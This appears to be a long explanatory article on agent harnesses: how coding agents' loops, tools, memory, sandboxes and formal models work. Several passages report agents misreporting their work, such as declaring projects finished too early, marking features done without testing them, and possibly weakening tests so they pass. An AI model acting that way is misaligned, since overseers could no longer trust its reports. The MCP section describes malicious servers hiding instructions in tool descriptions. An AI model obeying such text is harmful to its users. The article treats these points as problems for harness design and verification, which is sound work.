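# Agent harnesses: the software that lets language models act, and why it is hard to verify

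## What an agent harness is and how it runs a language model

An agent harness is the software around a language model that prepares the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests, keeps a record of the work and determines when the work stops. A model and a harness together make an agent, a system that can work on a task such as "repair this program" over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two well-known harnesses for programming. Both work from a terminal, read and edit project files, and run commands on them. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) borrows the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" from a writer named Trivedy. Under this definition, all code and configuration outside the model belong to the harness. "Scaffold" is an older word for the same thing.

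### What the model lacks

A language model takes in text and produces more text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls it "a machine for continuing text" and concludes that the purpose of a harness is to supply, at every step, the text the model needs for the task and nothing misleading. The model's context window limits how much text the harness can supply. It is the maximum number of tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, that the model can handle in one call, including its output.

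A language model produces text, and another program has to carry out any action the text describes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own". If a model's output contains the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, no test runs until another program executes the command.

The model also keeps nothing between calls. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface for developers is stateless by default, so a developer sends the full conversation again with each request. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead, still outside the model, until five minutes after the last request.

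A harness automates what a person does by hand when fixing a program with a language model in a chat window. The person chooses which files to show the model, copies its answer back, runs the program, pastes in any new error message, and decides when to give up.

### One repair, step by step

Anthropic documents a short session in its guide to the Agent SDK, a package that lets developers run Claude Code's loop in their own applications. The request is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (auth.ts is a source file). Accounts of other harnesses add detail about what happens between the steps.

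The harness first assembles the model's input. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) lists what Codex places before the user's request: standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the isolated computing environment in which actions run), any instructions the user keeps on file, and the current folder and shell. Each tool definition has a name, a plain English description and a schema (a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts). For example, Codex's shell tool requires a command and also accepts a working folder and a time limit.

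The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for the harness to perform an action. In Anthropic's example, the first call names Bash, the command-line tool, and contains the command `npm test`. In Codex, a tool call is a record with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier that the harness later attaches to the result.

Before running a call, the harness checks that it is valid, for example that no argument is missing and that the user's rules allow it. Anthropic's SDK compares each call with the user's allow and deny rules. When it blocks a call, it sends the model a rejection message instead of a result, and the model typically tries another approach. How a harness handles invalid calls can decide a run's outcome. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in several harnesses, one of which, OpenHands, ends a run after repeated identical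 failing actions. That rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without the text to be inserted. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before any code was written. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

Then the harness executes the call, ideally inside the sandbox. Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, so external tools that the user connects need their own protection. Execution also needs a time limit. The PI harness sets none by default for shell commands, and Li and colleagues found 34 PI runs stuck in a final command that never returned, so the model received no error to react to.

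In the example, `npm test` finishes and reports three failures. Real test output can be very long, so harnesses trim results before the model sees them. The harness in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) showed the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time. If a search produced more than 50 matches, it withheld all of them and suggested a narrower query.

The harness appends the trimmed result to the history and calls the model again with the full history. On the second pass, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of `npm test`. The harness executes these in that order because both can change files. All three tests pass. On the fourth pass, the model produces only a sentence, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now", and the loop ends.

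The loop ends because the reply contains no tool call. The tests passed, but the loop would have stopped in the same way if the model had written the same sentence without running any. Li and colleagues report that many of the remaining failures in their runs happen at this point, when an agent treats its own check as proof that the task is done. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) describes a minimal but stricter harness that re-runs the project's tests itself at every step and reports success only if they pass, whatever the model writes.

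The loop can also end by reaching a limit. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two passes would have stopped the loop before the edit. Spending can exceed a cap because the price of a response is known only once it arrives. The response that exceeds the cap is still charged in full, as is anything helper agents spend before the harness has stopped them.

Because every call resends the history, long sessions get expensive. If each pass adds about the same amount of text, n passes send 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 portions, which grows with the square of n. Bolin explains that Codex avoids most of the repeated computation through caching. OpenAI's servers reuse earlier work as long as the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, so when the user changes folder mid-session, Codex adds a message with the new folder instead of editing the old message. Trimming old history breaks the prefix and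 loses some of that saving, but it becomes necessary when the history no longer fits in the context window. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for overflow after every tool result. Past a threshold, a harness uses compaction, which shortens the history, usually by replacing it with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in compaction, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request.

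### Model, harness, environment and grader

In the repair of auth.ts, the model is Claude, the harness is the SDK with the developer's settings, and the environment is whatever the actions read and change, here the project's files and the shell. Writers draw the line between harness and environment in different places. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* counts the file system and the sandbox as parts of the harness because the harness supplies them. Separating the two is still useful in practice, because compaction may drop the edit to auth.ts from the conversation while the edited file remains on disk.

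A grader, used only for scoring, is the program or person that determines whether the agent solved a benchmark task. It could examine either of two things that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes: the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of everything the agent received, produced and did, and the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A trajectory may end with the message that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the final sentence about auth.ts is part of the trajectory.

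"Harness" also has a second meaning, and the two are often confused. An evaluation harness is the software that runs a benchmark. It hands out the tasks, records the attempts, runs the graders and adds up the scores. Macedo distinguishes the two by their loops. The evaluation harness loops over tasks, while the agent harness loops over the steps inside one task, with each step depending on what the previous one returned. An experiment in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used both kinds. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the agent harness was Terminus-2, which types keystrokes into a terminal. The environment was a Docker container, a packaged and isolated computer system, and an evaluation harness named Harbor did the scoring. This combination solved 21 of 36 tasks, but that score alone doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 and Terminus-2 each contributed.

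One way to compare models is to run them all in the same harness. SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems, has a separate leaderboard for models run in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models.

SWE-bench Verified is one of two benchmarks that recur throughout the research on harnesses. It consists of 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code, and passes only if hidden tests confirm that the bug is fixed and that everything that worked before still works. OpenAI produced this reviewed selection of problems in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its article *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training.

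Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks such as compiling software, training a model or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Researchers still use this version, although *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) finds that at least six of its top ten agents are tied on pass rate. Li and colleagues, however, had moved on to Terminal-Bench 4 by October 2026.

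In the auth.ts session, Claude could run `npm test` any number of times and read the failures, but agents can't see the tests in these benchmarks. Terminal-Bench's hidden tests examine the final state of the files or the behaviour of the finished program. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) set separate time limits of an hour per task for the agent and ten minutes for the grader's tests.

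### Where the loop and the word came from

The loop is older than the name. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a language model alternate between reasoning and acting without changing the model itself. In their notation the agent picks its action at step t on the basis of a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each o is an observation from the environment and each a is an action. They also let the model produce thoughts. A thought has no effect outside and brings back no observation. It simply joins the context for the next step. Codex's growing input is recognisably the same sequence, with tool calls as the actions.

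The surrounding software was very small. For questions of fact, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer, and it got at most seven steps. The results were mixed. With Google's PaLM-540B model, ReAct scored 60.9% on Fever, a fact-checking test, against 56.3% for reasoning without actions, but on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA it scored slightly lower, at 27.4% against 29.4%. It did much better in a text-based game, which is played by taking actions. The model often failed by repeating the same thought and action. OpenHands's rule against identical failing actions addresses much the same problem.

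Yang and colleagues shifted attention from the prompt to the software. They argued that a language model is a new kind of user and needs its own interface, just as human programmers have editors designed for them. Using SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the 2,294 problems in the original SWE-bench. The best earlier system, which did not interact with the code, solved 3.8%. A fairer comparison is with the same model in an ordinary command shell. On a subset of 300 problems, the model solved 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with the plain shell, or 7.3% with the shell and no worked demonstration to imitate. I would put the gain at seven percentage points rather than nearly eleven, because SWE-agent also had a demonstration.

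Macedo traces the word "harness" from an Old French term for armour to the straps that tie a draught animal to a cart. Programmers later used it for the test harness, a set of scripts that runs code under controlled conditions, and machine-learning researchers used it for the evaluation harness. Its use for software that runs an agent spread in 2025 and 2026. The blog post *Agent Harness in 2026* (2026) says Anthropic was already using the word this way in 2025, and reports that a search for an official definition from the US standards agency NIST found none. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* began with one contributor's confusion after ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference where everyone seemed to explain the word differently. By July the United Nations University had a policy report on the subject, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*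 (2026).

Macedo proposes four conditions for counting software as an agent harness. It must run a loop in which each step depends on the last observation, give the model tools that can alter an environment, select what enters the context, and have at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Autocomplete in a code editor doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a pipeline that always runs the same steps in the same order. Some systems are harder to classify. Macedo requires the selection of context to depend on content, so cutting by size alone doesn't count. SWE-agent shortens every observation before the last five to a single line, whatever it contains, so it can meet this condition only through its search tools and file viewer.

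### What "code-centred" means

Many harnesses, such as those that steer a web browser, have little to do with programming. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) focuses on systems in which code is the medium between the model and its task, and it attributes code's usefulness to three properties.

Code is executable, so the harness can run a model's output and observe the result. It is also inspectable. When `npm test` fails, the harness gets a structured trace of the failure, which it can store and feed back to the model. Finally, code is stateful, because the current program holds the progress made so far. A new session with no memory of the first could open `auth.ts` and continue from the repaired version.

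The survey uses "code" broadly to include tests, schemas, tool definitions, repositories, configuration files, formal proofs, and the logs and traces that running programs produce. The term excludes human intent, physical state, raw perception and the model's internal reasoning. Software can record or estimate parts of these, but only the resulting records or estimates count as code, such as a log of a robot's position but not the position itself.

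Fu and colleagues also distinguish the infrastructure a harness provides in advance, such as its sandbox and permission rules, from the code an agent writes as it works. An agent may write a regression test (a test that checks whether an old fault has returned), a temporary tool or a small script, then run it, revise it and leave it for another agent. They consider this agent-written code less explored than the infrastructure.

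The survey's claim that executable output has "formally verifiable outcomes" is too strong for most of these artefacts. A proof checker can establish that a proof follows from its premises, but an ordinary test run establishes only that particular tests passed on a particular version of the program. Whether those tests express what the user wanted is a question about intent, which the survey itself places outside code. In the auth.ts session, weakening the three tests would also have made them pass.

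## What working harnesses contain, as read from their code and documentation

The repair of auth.ts needed only a shell and ways to read and edit files. Harnesses in daily use contain far more, and two studies of their source code describe the parts. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) covers thirteen open-source ones and leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic does not publish its source. *Harness Engineering* relies on a copy that circulated in March 2026, so its details of Claude Code may no longer match the program Anthropic ships.

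### Tools

The smallest design has a single tool. mini-SWE-agent runs the model's command in a Bash shell and appends the output to the history. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. The model reads, searches and edits files with ordinary shell programs such as `sed`. Each command runs in a new shell, so a change of folder doesn't carry over, and the model has to put `cd` in front of any command that needs to run in a different folder.

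Claude Code has 43 typed tools and the open-source harness OpenCode has 17. A typed tool takes named arguments of a fixed kind, so the harness can determine before running a call whether it reads or writes, and usually which file it affects. Claude Code uses this information to run some calls in parallel. If the model requests three file reads in one reply, they run together, while an edit runs on its own. Claude Code treats a tool as unsafe to run in parallel unless its programmer has marked it safe. A shell command reaches the harness as a plain string, without this information. OpenCode recovers some of it by parsing each command into a syntax tree and working out which paths the command touches.

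Tools take up context because the harness sends their definitions with every request. Claude Code therefore starts the model with a core set of tools and a search tool, and withholds most other definitions until the model searches for them. Hermes, an assistant from Nous Research, withholds definitions only when those of add-on tools would fill more than 10% of the context window. It then replaces them with three tools for searching, describing and calling the add-on tools. Claude Code's overhead is still large. *Claude Code Sends 4.7x More Tokens Than OpenCode Before Reading Your Prompt* (2026), by Systima, a consultancy that sells advice on cutting such costs, bases its title figure on measurements of both harnesses as installed.

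Hermes repairs small errors when it validates a tool call. For example, if the schema requires a number and the model sends the text "42", Hermes converts it. Pi, a deliberately small harness from the company Earendil, refuses to run any tool call from a reply that was cut off by the length limit. Such a reply may end in the middle of a tool call, and Pi's parser can often complete the fragment into something valid. Without this rule, an edit with half its replacement text would pass validation and damage the file.

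The designs differ most in how they edit files. Claude Code's edit tool takes an old string and a new one, and normally requires the old string to occur exactly once in the file. If `return null` appears twice in auth.ts, the call fails and the model has to quote more of the surrounding code. Gemini CLI first looks for an exact match, then ignores differences in whitespace, then tries looser patterns and approximate matching, and finally uses a model to repair the failed request. Mistral Vibe dropped its own search-and-replace tool between April and July 2026 in favour of exact matching. Barbaste and colleagues take the switch as evidence that stronger models need less tolerance from their tools. However, they mention in a footnote that the old tool used approximate matching only to suggest near misses in error messages and never to apply an edit, which weakens the example.

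After a command runs, the harness can trim its output. Suppose `npm test` had printed several thousand lines, mostly progress messages and calls inside libraries. A harness can save the whole report to a file and give the model the name of the failing test, the key stack frames (the function calls in the project's own code that led to the error) and a link to the file. The model can then open the full report if it needs more. But a filter that drops the one frame in auth.ts would send the model to the wrong file, and the model might never detect that it needs the full report.

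Users can add behaviour through hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points, such as just before or after a tool call. In Mistral Vibe, a hook before the call can block it or rewrite its arguments, and a hook after the call can add text to the result. A hook runs regardless of what the model does, but an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. OpenCode's edit tool appears to rely on the prompt alone to make the model read a file before editing it. Its description states that an edit will otherwise fail, but Barbaste and colleagues searched the tool's source and found nothing that keeps track of reads.

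The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way to connect a harness to a separate program, called a server, that offers tools. The harness receives the names, descriptions and schemas of the server's tools and adds them to the model's list. When the model calls one, the harness forwards the arguments to the server and adds the result to the history. A company can write one server for its issue tracker and use it with several harnesses. Eight of the eleven harnesses support MCP. MCP also lets outsiders put text into the model's context, so a malicious server can hide instructions to the model in a tool description. Hermes scans tool descriptions for such instructions.

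Pi's documentation rejects MCP and advises users to "build CLI tools with READMEs", meaning ordinary command-line programs with written instructions. Pi and eight of the other harnesses do support skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. Most harnesses put only its name and description in the prompt and load the rest when the model needs it.

### Planning and delegation

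Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe each have a planning mode, in which the model can inspect a project but not change it. In Mistral Vibe's planning mode, the agent can write only to a plan file. To leave the mode, the model calls a special tool, and the harness waits for the user to review the plan. OpenCode runs its normal loop for planning but changes the permissions so that edits fail except in plan files. A plan saved on disk survives compaction. Claude Code also gives the model a tool for maintaining a task list.

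A harness can also order its work by a repository's dependencies, meaning which parts of the code use which others. If fixing auth.ts changes a function's arguments, every caller of that function needs an edit too. A planner can look up those callers in a dependency graph, add them to the task list, and repeat the search for any caller whose own interface has to change. Aider, one of the earliest coding agents, uses similar information to help the model find code, but the model still has to work out what to edit. Aider parses the code, ranks functions and classes by their relevance to the conversation, and shows the model a map of the top ones, limited to 1,024 tokens by default. Barbaste and colleagues found no other ranked map in their sample.

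Most harnesses pursue one line of work at a time. Seven of the thirteen harnesses Rombaut examined use a plain ReAct loop as their main control structure. Agentless instead runs a fixed sequence of finding the fault, generating repairs and ranking them. Moatless Tools does the most to explore alternatives, using Monte Carlo tree search. Each node in the tree is a state that an attempted repair has reached. The harness picks a promising node, lets the model take one more action from there and scores the result. It then passes the score back to every earlier node on that path, so that later choices favour branches that have scored well.

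Tree search lets an agent abandon a bad repair and resume from an earlier state. But it costs money to run many actions that contribute nothing to the final patch, and the quality of the search's choices depends on how accurate its scores are. Barbaste and colleagues sort the loops of the eleven harnesses they studied into three types, none of which is tree search. Their sample consists mainly of products, while Rombaut's includes many systems that researchers built for SWE-bench.

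Nine of the eleven harnesses can delegate tasks to sub-agents. A sub-agent is another run of the loop with its own context. The parent usually receives only a final report, so a sub-agent can read forty files to find out where login sessions expire and return a single paragraph. The harnesses differ in what the child inherits. Codex can pass on all the turns of the conversation or only the last few, without the intermediate tool calls and reasoning. Hermes starts each child with an empty history. By default, it runs at most three children at once, gives each 50 rounds, and prevents them from starting their own sub-agents. Claude Code allows sub-agents to start others. It copies the parent's system prompt to the child exactly so that the child can reuse cached computation.

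Barbaste and colleagues write that harnesses mostly use delegation to explore the code, and seldom to have several agents write it in parallel. That fits the design of the tools, but source code can't show what users delegate.

### Memory and compaction

"Memory" means several things in a harness. Working memory is the text currently in the context window. Repository memory is knowledge about the project stored in its files, often in one named AGENTS.md. Codex joins all such files from the project's top folder down to the current folder. Mistral Vibe loads the top folder's file at the start and loads a nested one only when the model reads a file under that folder. To find code, all eleven harnesses rely on text search, file names and parsers. None searches code by vector embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), although this is common in other software built on language models.

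Experience memory holds lessons from earlier runs. After Hermes completes a task, a background agent may write a new skill based on that task or correct an old one. Gemini CLI also has an agent that reads past sessions and drafts skills, but the drafts go to an inbox, where the user decides whether to apply them.

Long-term memory holds facts that should outlast a session. Codex builds it in two stages. A model first extracts facts from each recent session into a database, with secrets removed. A sub-agent with no network access then merges them into a set of files under version control. Hermes keeps only two text files, of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and finds old conversations by ordinary text search without calling a model. Pi and mini-SWE-agent have no long-term memory. This has an advantage, since a false "fact" in a memory file can mislead every later session. Gemini CLI's inbox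 gives the user a chance to catch such an error before it does.

Compaction is more uniform, with seven of the eleven harnesses having a model summarise the history once it passes a threshold. Claude Code starts when about 13,000 tokens of usable space remain. It replaces images with short markers, groups the messages by request and has the model summarise them. It then puts up to five files back into the context, so the model doesn't have to work from a description of code it was just editing. OpenCode has its summarising agent merge the previous summary with the new material, under headings such as "Objective" and "Next Move". Because each summary builds on the last, a detail left out of one is unlikely to appear in later ones.

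For this reason, some harnesses store the full record elsewhere. OpenHands writes every event to a permanent log and uses that log to build the history it sends to the model. Compaction adds an event to the log and deletes nothing. Hermes closes the session at each compaction and opens a new one linked to it, so a later search can still reach the original text. Neither method guarantees that the model will retrieve what it needs, because the compacted context may not indicate that anything relevant is missing.

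Adding components doesn't always improve a harness. An earlier version of OpenHands had ten modules for shortening history, and the current one has three. Barbaste and colleagues infer that most of the specialised modules proved unnecessary.

### Two accounts of work across many sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) covers tasks that last hours or days and outgrow one context window. Another writer's summary, with the same title, lists the failures that prompted the harness design. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes. Agents in later sessions saw the existing work and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

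Anthropic's solution divides the work between two agents. The guide *Initializer + Coding Agent* sets out which files each one handles. The initializer runs once. It reads the specification and writes a start-up script, a feature list and a progress file, then makes the first commit in Git, the version-control system. The coding agent then runs as many times as necessary. It starts each session by reading the commit history, the progress file and the feature list, then picks the most important unfinished feature. It works on one feature at a time and leaves the code in a clean state, with notes for the next session.

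The list makes it harder for the coding agent to conclude too early that the project is finished, because the unfinished features are still on it. But the agent also updates the list, so if it wrongly marks a feature as done, the next session will start from an incorrect list. Anthropic gave the agent testing tools for this reason. VentureBeat reports that the tools helped the agent find bugs that weren't obvious from the code, and that Anthropic called the design "one possible set of solutions". Anthropic had not established whether one general-purpose agent or several specialised ones work better. In a later design, it used three specialised agents, one each for planning, building and evaluation.

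*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that a small team built over five months from an empty repository, with Codex writing every line. It grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 merged sets of changes.

The team first put all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md. The file took up context that the task needed, and its rules went out of date without anyone noticing. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a documentation folder. The folder holds designs, product specifications and a generated description of the database. For complex work it also holds execution plans, where a new session can read what earlier sessions did and why. Codex can't see decisions made in a chat channel or a meeting until someone adds them to the repository.

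Automatic checks confirm that the documents are current and properly linked. A recurring agent also looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. The team put repair instructions in the error messages of its own code checks, so a rule enters the agent's context only after the agent has broken it. Codex tended to copy weak patterns already in the code. Engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning these up, and later handed the job to background agents.

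Successive sessions building one thing share Anthropic's progress file, while many agents working on different tasks share OpenAI's documentation folder. Both companies rely on plain files and version control instead of a special memory system. Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand, but nobody built it by hand for comparison. Lopopolo also warns that the results depend on this repository's structure and tools.

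### Sandboxes

A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. A micro virtual machine boots a small kernel of its own, so an attacker who breaks that kernel must still get past another barrier. Micro virtual machines usually use more time and memory than containers. OpenHands can run its actions in Docker containers, and Pi has an optional extension for micro virtual machines.

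Codex instead restricts an ordinary process with features of the operating system. On Linux it makes the file system read-only, opens selected folders for writing, and can cut off the network. Even inside a writable folder, it keeps the Git data and Codex's own settings read-only, so that an agent confined to one project can't change the project's history or the rules that confine it.

Many harnesses also let the user return to an earlier point in a session. OpenCode keeps a hidden Git repository for each project, separate from the user's own, and takes snapshots before and after every step, so a user can restore the conversation and the files together. Pi stores a conversation as a tree but doesn't restore files, so a user who returns to an earlier message may find that the code no longer matches it. OpenHands can replay a session from its event log. The replay reproduces what the agent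 received at the time, whereas running the same commands again could give different results, for example if a website had changed.

Snapshots can't undo anything outside the sandbox, such as an email or a payment. Passwords and access keys also need separate treatment, because a command inside the sandbox may inherit them from the harness. Gemini CLI removes environment variables with names containing words like TOKEN or SECRET before running each command. Omnigent, a program from Databricks that runs other companies' harnesses, keeps only placeholders in its sandbox, and a proxy replaces them with the real keys as a request leaves. This prevents the agent from leaking the keys, but it can still misuse the services they open.

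Isolation also does nothing to prevent bad changes to files that the agent may edit, such as weakened tests.

### Pi, OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw

*A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 30 November 2026) compares four open-source harnesses based on their code. It starts with TinyAgent, a teaching example of around 600 lines that Grootendorst and a co-author wrote for a book, then covers the four real systems in order of complexity, beginning with Pi, the most minimal. OpenCode runs as a server to which a terminal, a browser or an editor can connect. Hermes and OpenClaw add the functions of a personal assistant, such as scheduled tasks and links to chat services. OpenClaw has more than 30 such links.

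Barbaste and colleagues give comparable figures for all four, from releases available in July 2026.

| Harness | Lines of code | Built-in tools | Sub-agents | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | about 80,000–110,000 | 7, of which the model gets 4 by default | only through an extension | none built in |
| OpenCode | about 578,000 | 17 | child sessions, in parallel | none |
| Hermes | about 642,000 | 69 | up to 3 at once by default | depends on where commands run: none locally, containers as an option |
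| OpenClaw | over 500,000 | at least 109 | separate processes | none |

Line counts exaggerate the differences in how the agents work. About three fifths of OpenCode's code belongs to its user interfaces and the software that connects them. Pi is small partly because it leaves some features for users to add. Earendil's *Pi Coding Agent* says Pi skips sub-agents and a planning mode, and invites users to have Pi build what they want. Pi's repository includes 78 example extensions, many of which reproduce features built into other harnesses.

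Pi's lack of isolation is also deliberate. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That is a fair warning, but unless users add their own protection, the agent can do anything they can. Hermes focuses instead on hostile text, scanning instruction files, memories and skills for hidden commands. OpenCode focuses on permission rules for shell commands.

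The two sources disagree about OpenClaw. Grootendorst writes that all four harnesses share a coding core that can read, edit and execute code. Barbaste and colleagues found no editing tool in OpenClaw, which passed programming tasks to other agents through plugins. They read version 2026.6.11 and Grootendorst read 2026.10.3, so the program may have changed. Pi and OpenCode also reached new major versions in that period. The figures in the table are therefore little more than a guide to relative size.

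### A wider audit, and what reading code can show

*The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) is much broader but less detailed. Zaninotto's employer, the software firm Marmelab, audited 246 open-source repositories and read 57 publications on harnesses for programming. The firm chose repositories whose developers call them harnesses, and large and popular ones that contain a harness. It copied each one to find the date of its first commit, its latest activity, and the number of files in its `.claude` folder, where projects keep settings for Claude Code.

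The audit's table is sorted by popularity on GitHub. Of its first twenty entries, eight are complete agents, six are collections of things like skills, five are building blocks for other harnesses, and one is an orchestrator. Seven of the twenty began in 2026. Many of these projects were included because they were popular, so the sample is weak evidence about harnesses in general or private ones inside companies. The file count is also a poor measure of a harness, because it reflects how a project's own developers set up Claude Code. The table lists no such files for Codex, OpenCode, Pi or Hermes, though all four are harnesses.

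Reading code is a good way to learn whether a part exists and how it works. It is better than reading documentation, as OpenCode's unenforced rule about edits shows. But a part can exist in the code and never run. Hermes can stop an agent that repeats the same failing call eight times, but that stop is off by default.

The presence of a part in a harness doesn't show that it helps. Barbaste and colleagues didn't measure any running systems, and Rombaut avoided benchmark scores because they don't isolate the harness's contribution. Grootendorst suggests that a harness may influence results as much as the model or more, but the source code can't show whether this is true. Zaninotto cites one comparison of eight harnesses on 25 tasks and calls the difference it found "about the only thing anyone has properly measured".

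Ten harnesses with the same part may reflect far fewer than ten independent judgements that it works, because developers copy from one another. Barbaste and colleagues document a great deal of this copying. Codex took the names of Claude Code's hooks almost word for word, and comments in Hermes credit OpenCode for its method of matching edits. Barbaste and colleagues still treat widespread adoption as evidence when they describe the spread of delegation to sub-agents as convergent evolution, with separate teams arriving at the same solution.

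A part of a harness may also outlive its usefulness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, so the company added resets that gave the model a fresh context. When the company ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, it found that the resets were no longer needed. Reading the code would not have revealed this, because the resets were there in both cases.

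## What formal models of a harness define and what they can prove

The source code of a harness shows its parts, but not everything that could happen when an unpredictable model uses them. To show that something cannot happen in any run, researchers describe the harness mathematically and prove a statement about the description.

### Two definitions

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as a triple of procedures, h = (C_h, U_h, T_h). They planned to run the same models in different harnesses on medical tasks, so they first had to state what counts as the harness. A run begins in a state s_0. As long as T_h(s_t) = 0, the harness repeats three operations at each step t:

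c_t = C_h(s_t)

a_t ∼ π_m(· | c_t)

(o_t, s_{t+1}) ∼ U_h(· | s_t, a_t; x)

The state s_t holds the history, the files, the plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. C_h builds the context c_t from this state, and the model m produces a response a_t. The same context can lead to different responses, so π_m(· | c_t) is a probability distribution over them, and ∼ means that a_t is drawn at random from that distribution. U_h executes the response on the task x, collects the observation o_t and produces the next state. T_h determines when to stop.

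In the auth.ts session, C_h assembled the instructions, tool definitions and history. U_h ran `npm test` and added the result to the history. T_h ended the loop when a reply contained no tool call.

U_h covers a lot of ground here, including output checks, tool routing, summaries and changes to the outside world. That is no problem for comparing whole harnesses. A security rule needs a finer division, because it has to act between the model's request and its execution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, provide one. They define a harness as a running program with six interfaces:

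| Interface | What it does |
|---|---|
| Observe | turns raw feedback into something the model can use |
| Context | selects and formats instructions, history, tool descriptions and memory |
| Control | manages model calls, retries, delegation and stopping |
| Act | translates the model's proposals into operations on tools or the environment |
| Update | saves memory and files |
| Govern | enforces permissions, budgets and checks, and hands over the result |

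The environment has its own state e_t and gives off a raw signal x_t ∼ Ω(· | e_t), where Ω describes which signals each state can produce. For a task goal g, the harness and the model M then compute

o_t = Observe(x_t, μ_t), c_t = Context(g, o_{≤t}, μ_t), y_t ∼ M(· | c_t).

Here o_t is the processed observation, o_{≤t} is all observations up to step t, and μ_t is the harness's own memory. The model's output y_t is only a proposal. If the harness approves it, an action a_t changes the environment according to e_{t+1} ∼ T(· | e_t, a_t). In this definition, T describes how the environment behaves, not when to stop.

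Separating the reply y_t from the actions a_t lets a policy apply between them, since one reply may lead to no actions, one or several. The separation of μ_t from e_t allows for compaction, which changes μ_t but not e_t.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) includes rules in its definition of a harness, which it writes as (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ). A, T and R are the acting components, their tools and the resources they use. Π specifies which component may use which tools and resources, Φ limits what information components may share, and Σ governs how they delegate tasks, confirm actions and verify results. This definition suits systems of several agents, where a message between two components can break the rules even when each stays within its own permissions.

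### Safety and liveness

*Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses six components, H = (E, T, C, S, L, V): execution loop, tool registry, context manager, state store, lifecycle hooks and evaluation interface. Its abstract expands some of the letters differently, with S as "scope negotiation". The paper gives the harness the semantics of a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of labels, and the labelled steps that lead from one state to another. For example, "tests failing" could be a state, and "edit auth.ts" could label a step out of it.

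A run is then a path through the states, and claims about paths are of two basic kinds. A safety property means that a bad state never occurs, for example that the agent never uploads a password. A liveness property means that a good state eventually occurs, for example that the run stops or that the tests pass. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* uses the same distinction for agents written in a special programming language, and proves their properties from the program text alone. A language model has no such text to base a proof on, so proofs about harnesses usually allow the model to request anything and concern what the harness does with the requests.

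One upload of a password refutes the safety property, but no finite trajectory can refute the claim that the tests will eventually pass, because they might pass at the next step. A monitor that follows a single run can therefore enforce safety but not liveness, a limit that Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge for their own system in *Tether*. The two kinds of property are also in tension, because an agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property that holds at the start but does nothing to make the tests pass.

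A harness can turn some liveness properties into safety properties by adding a limit. With a limit of 50 passes, "the run eventually stops" becomes "the run never makes a 51st pass", which a counter can enforce. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that harness loops terminate and bounds their spending before a run starts. Its completion theorem requires that the checker be separate from the agent and that the two can't write to the same parts of the work under review. Microsoft's Agent Framework can limit its loops, but it runs its evaluators in the same runtime as the agent, so the completion theorem doesn't apply.

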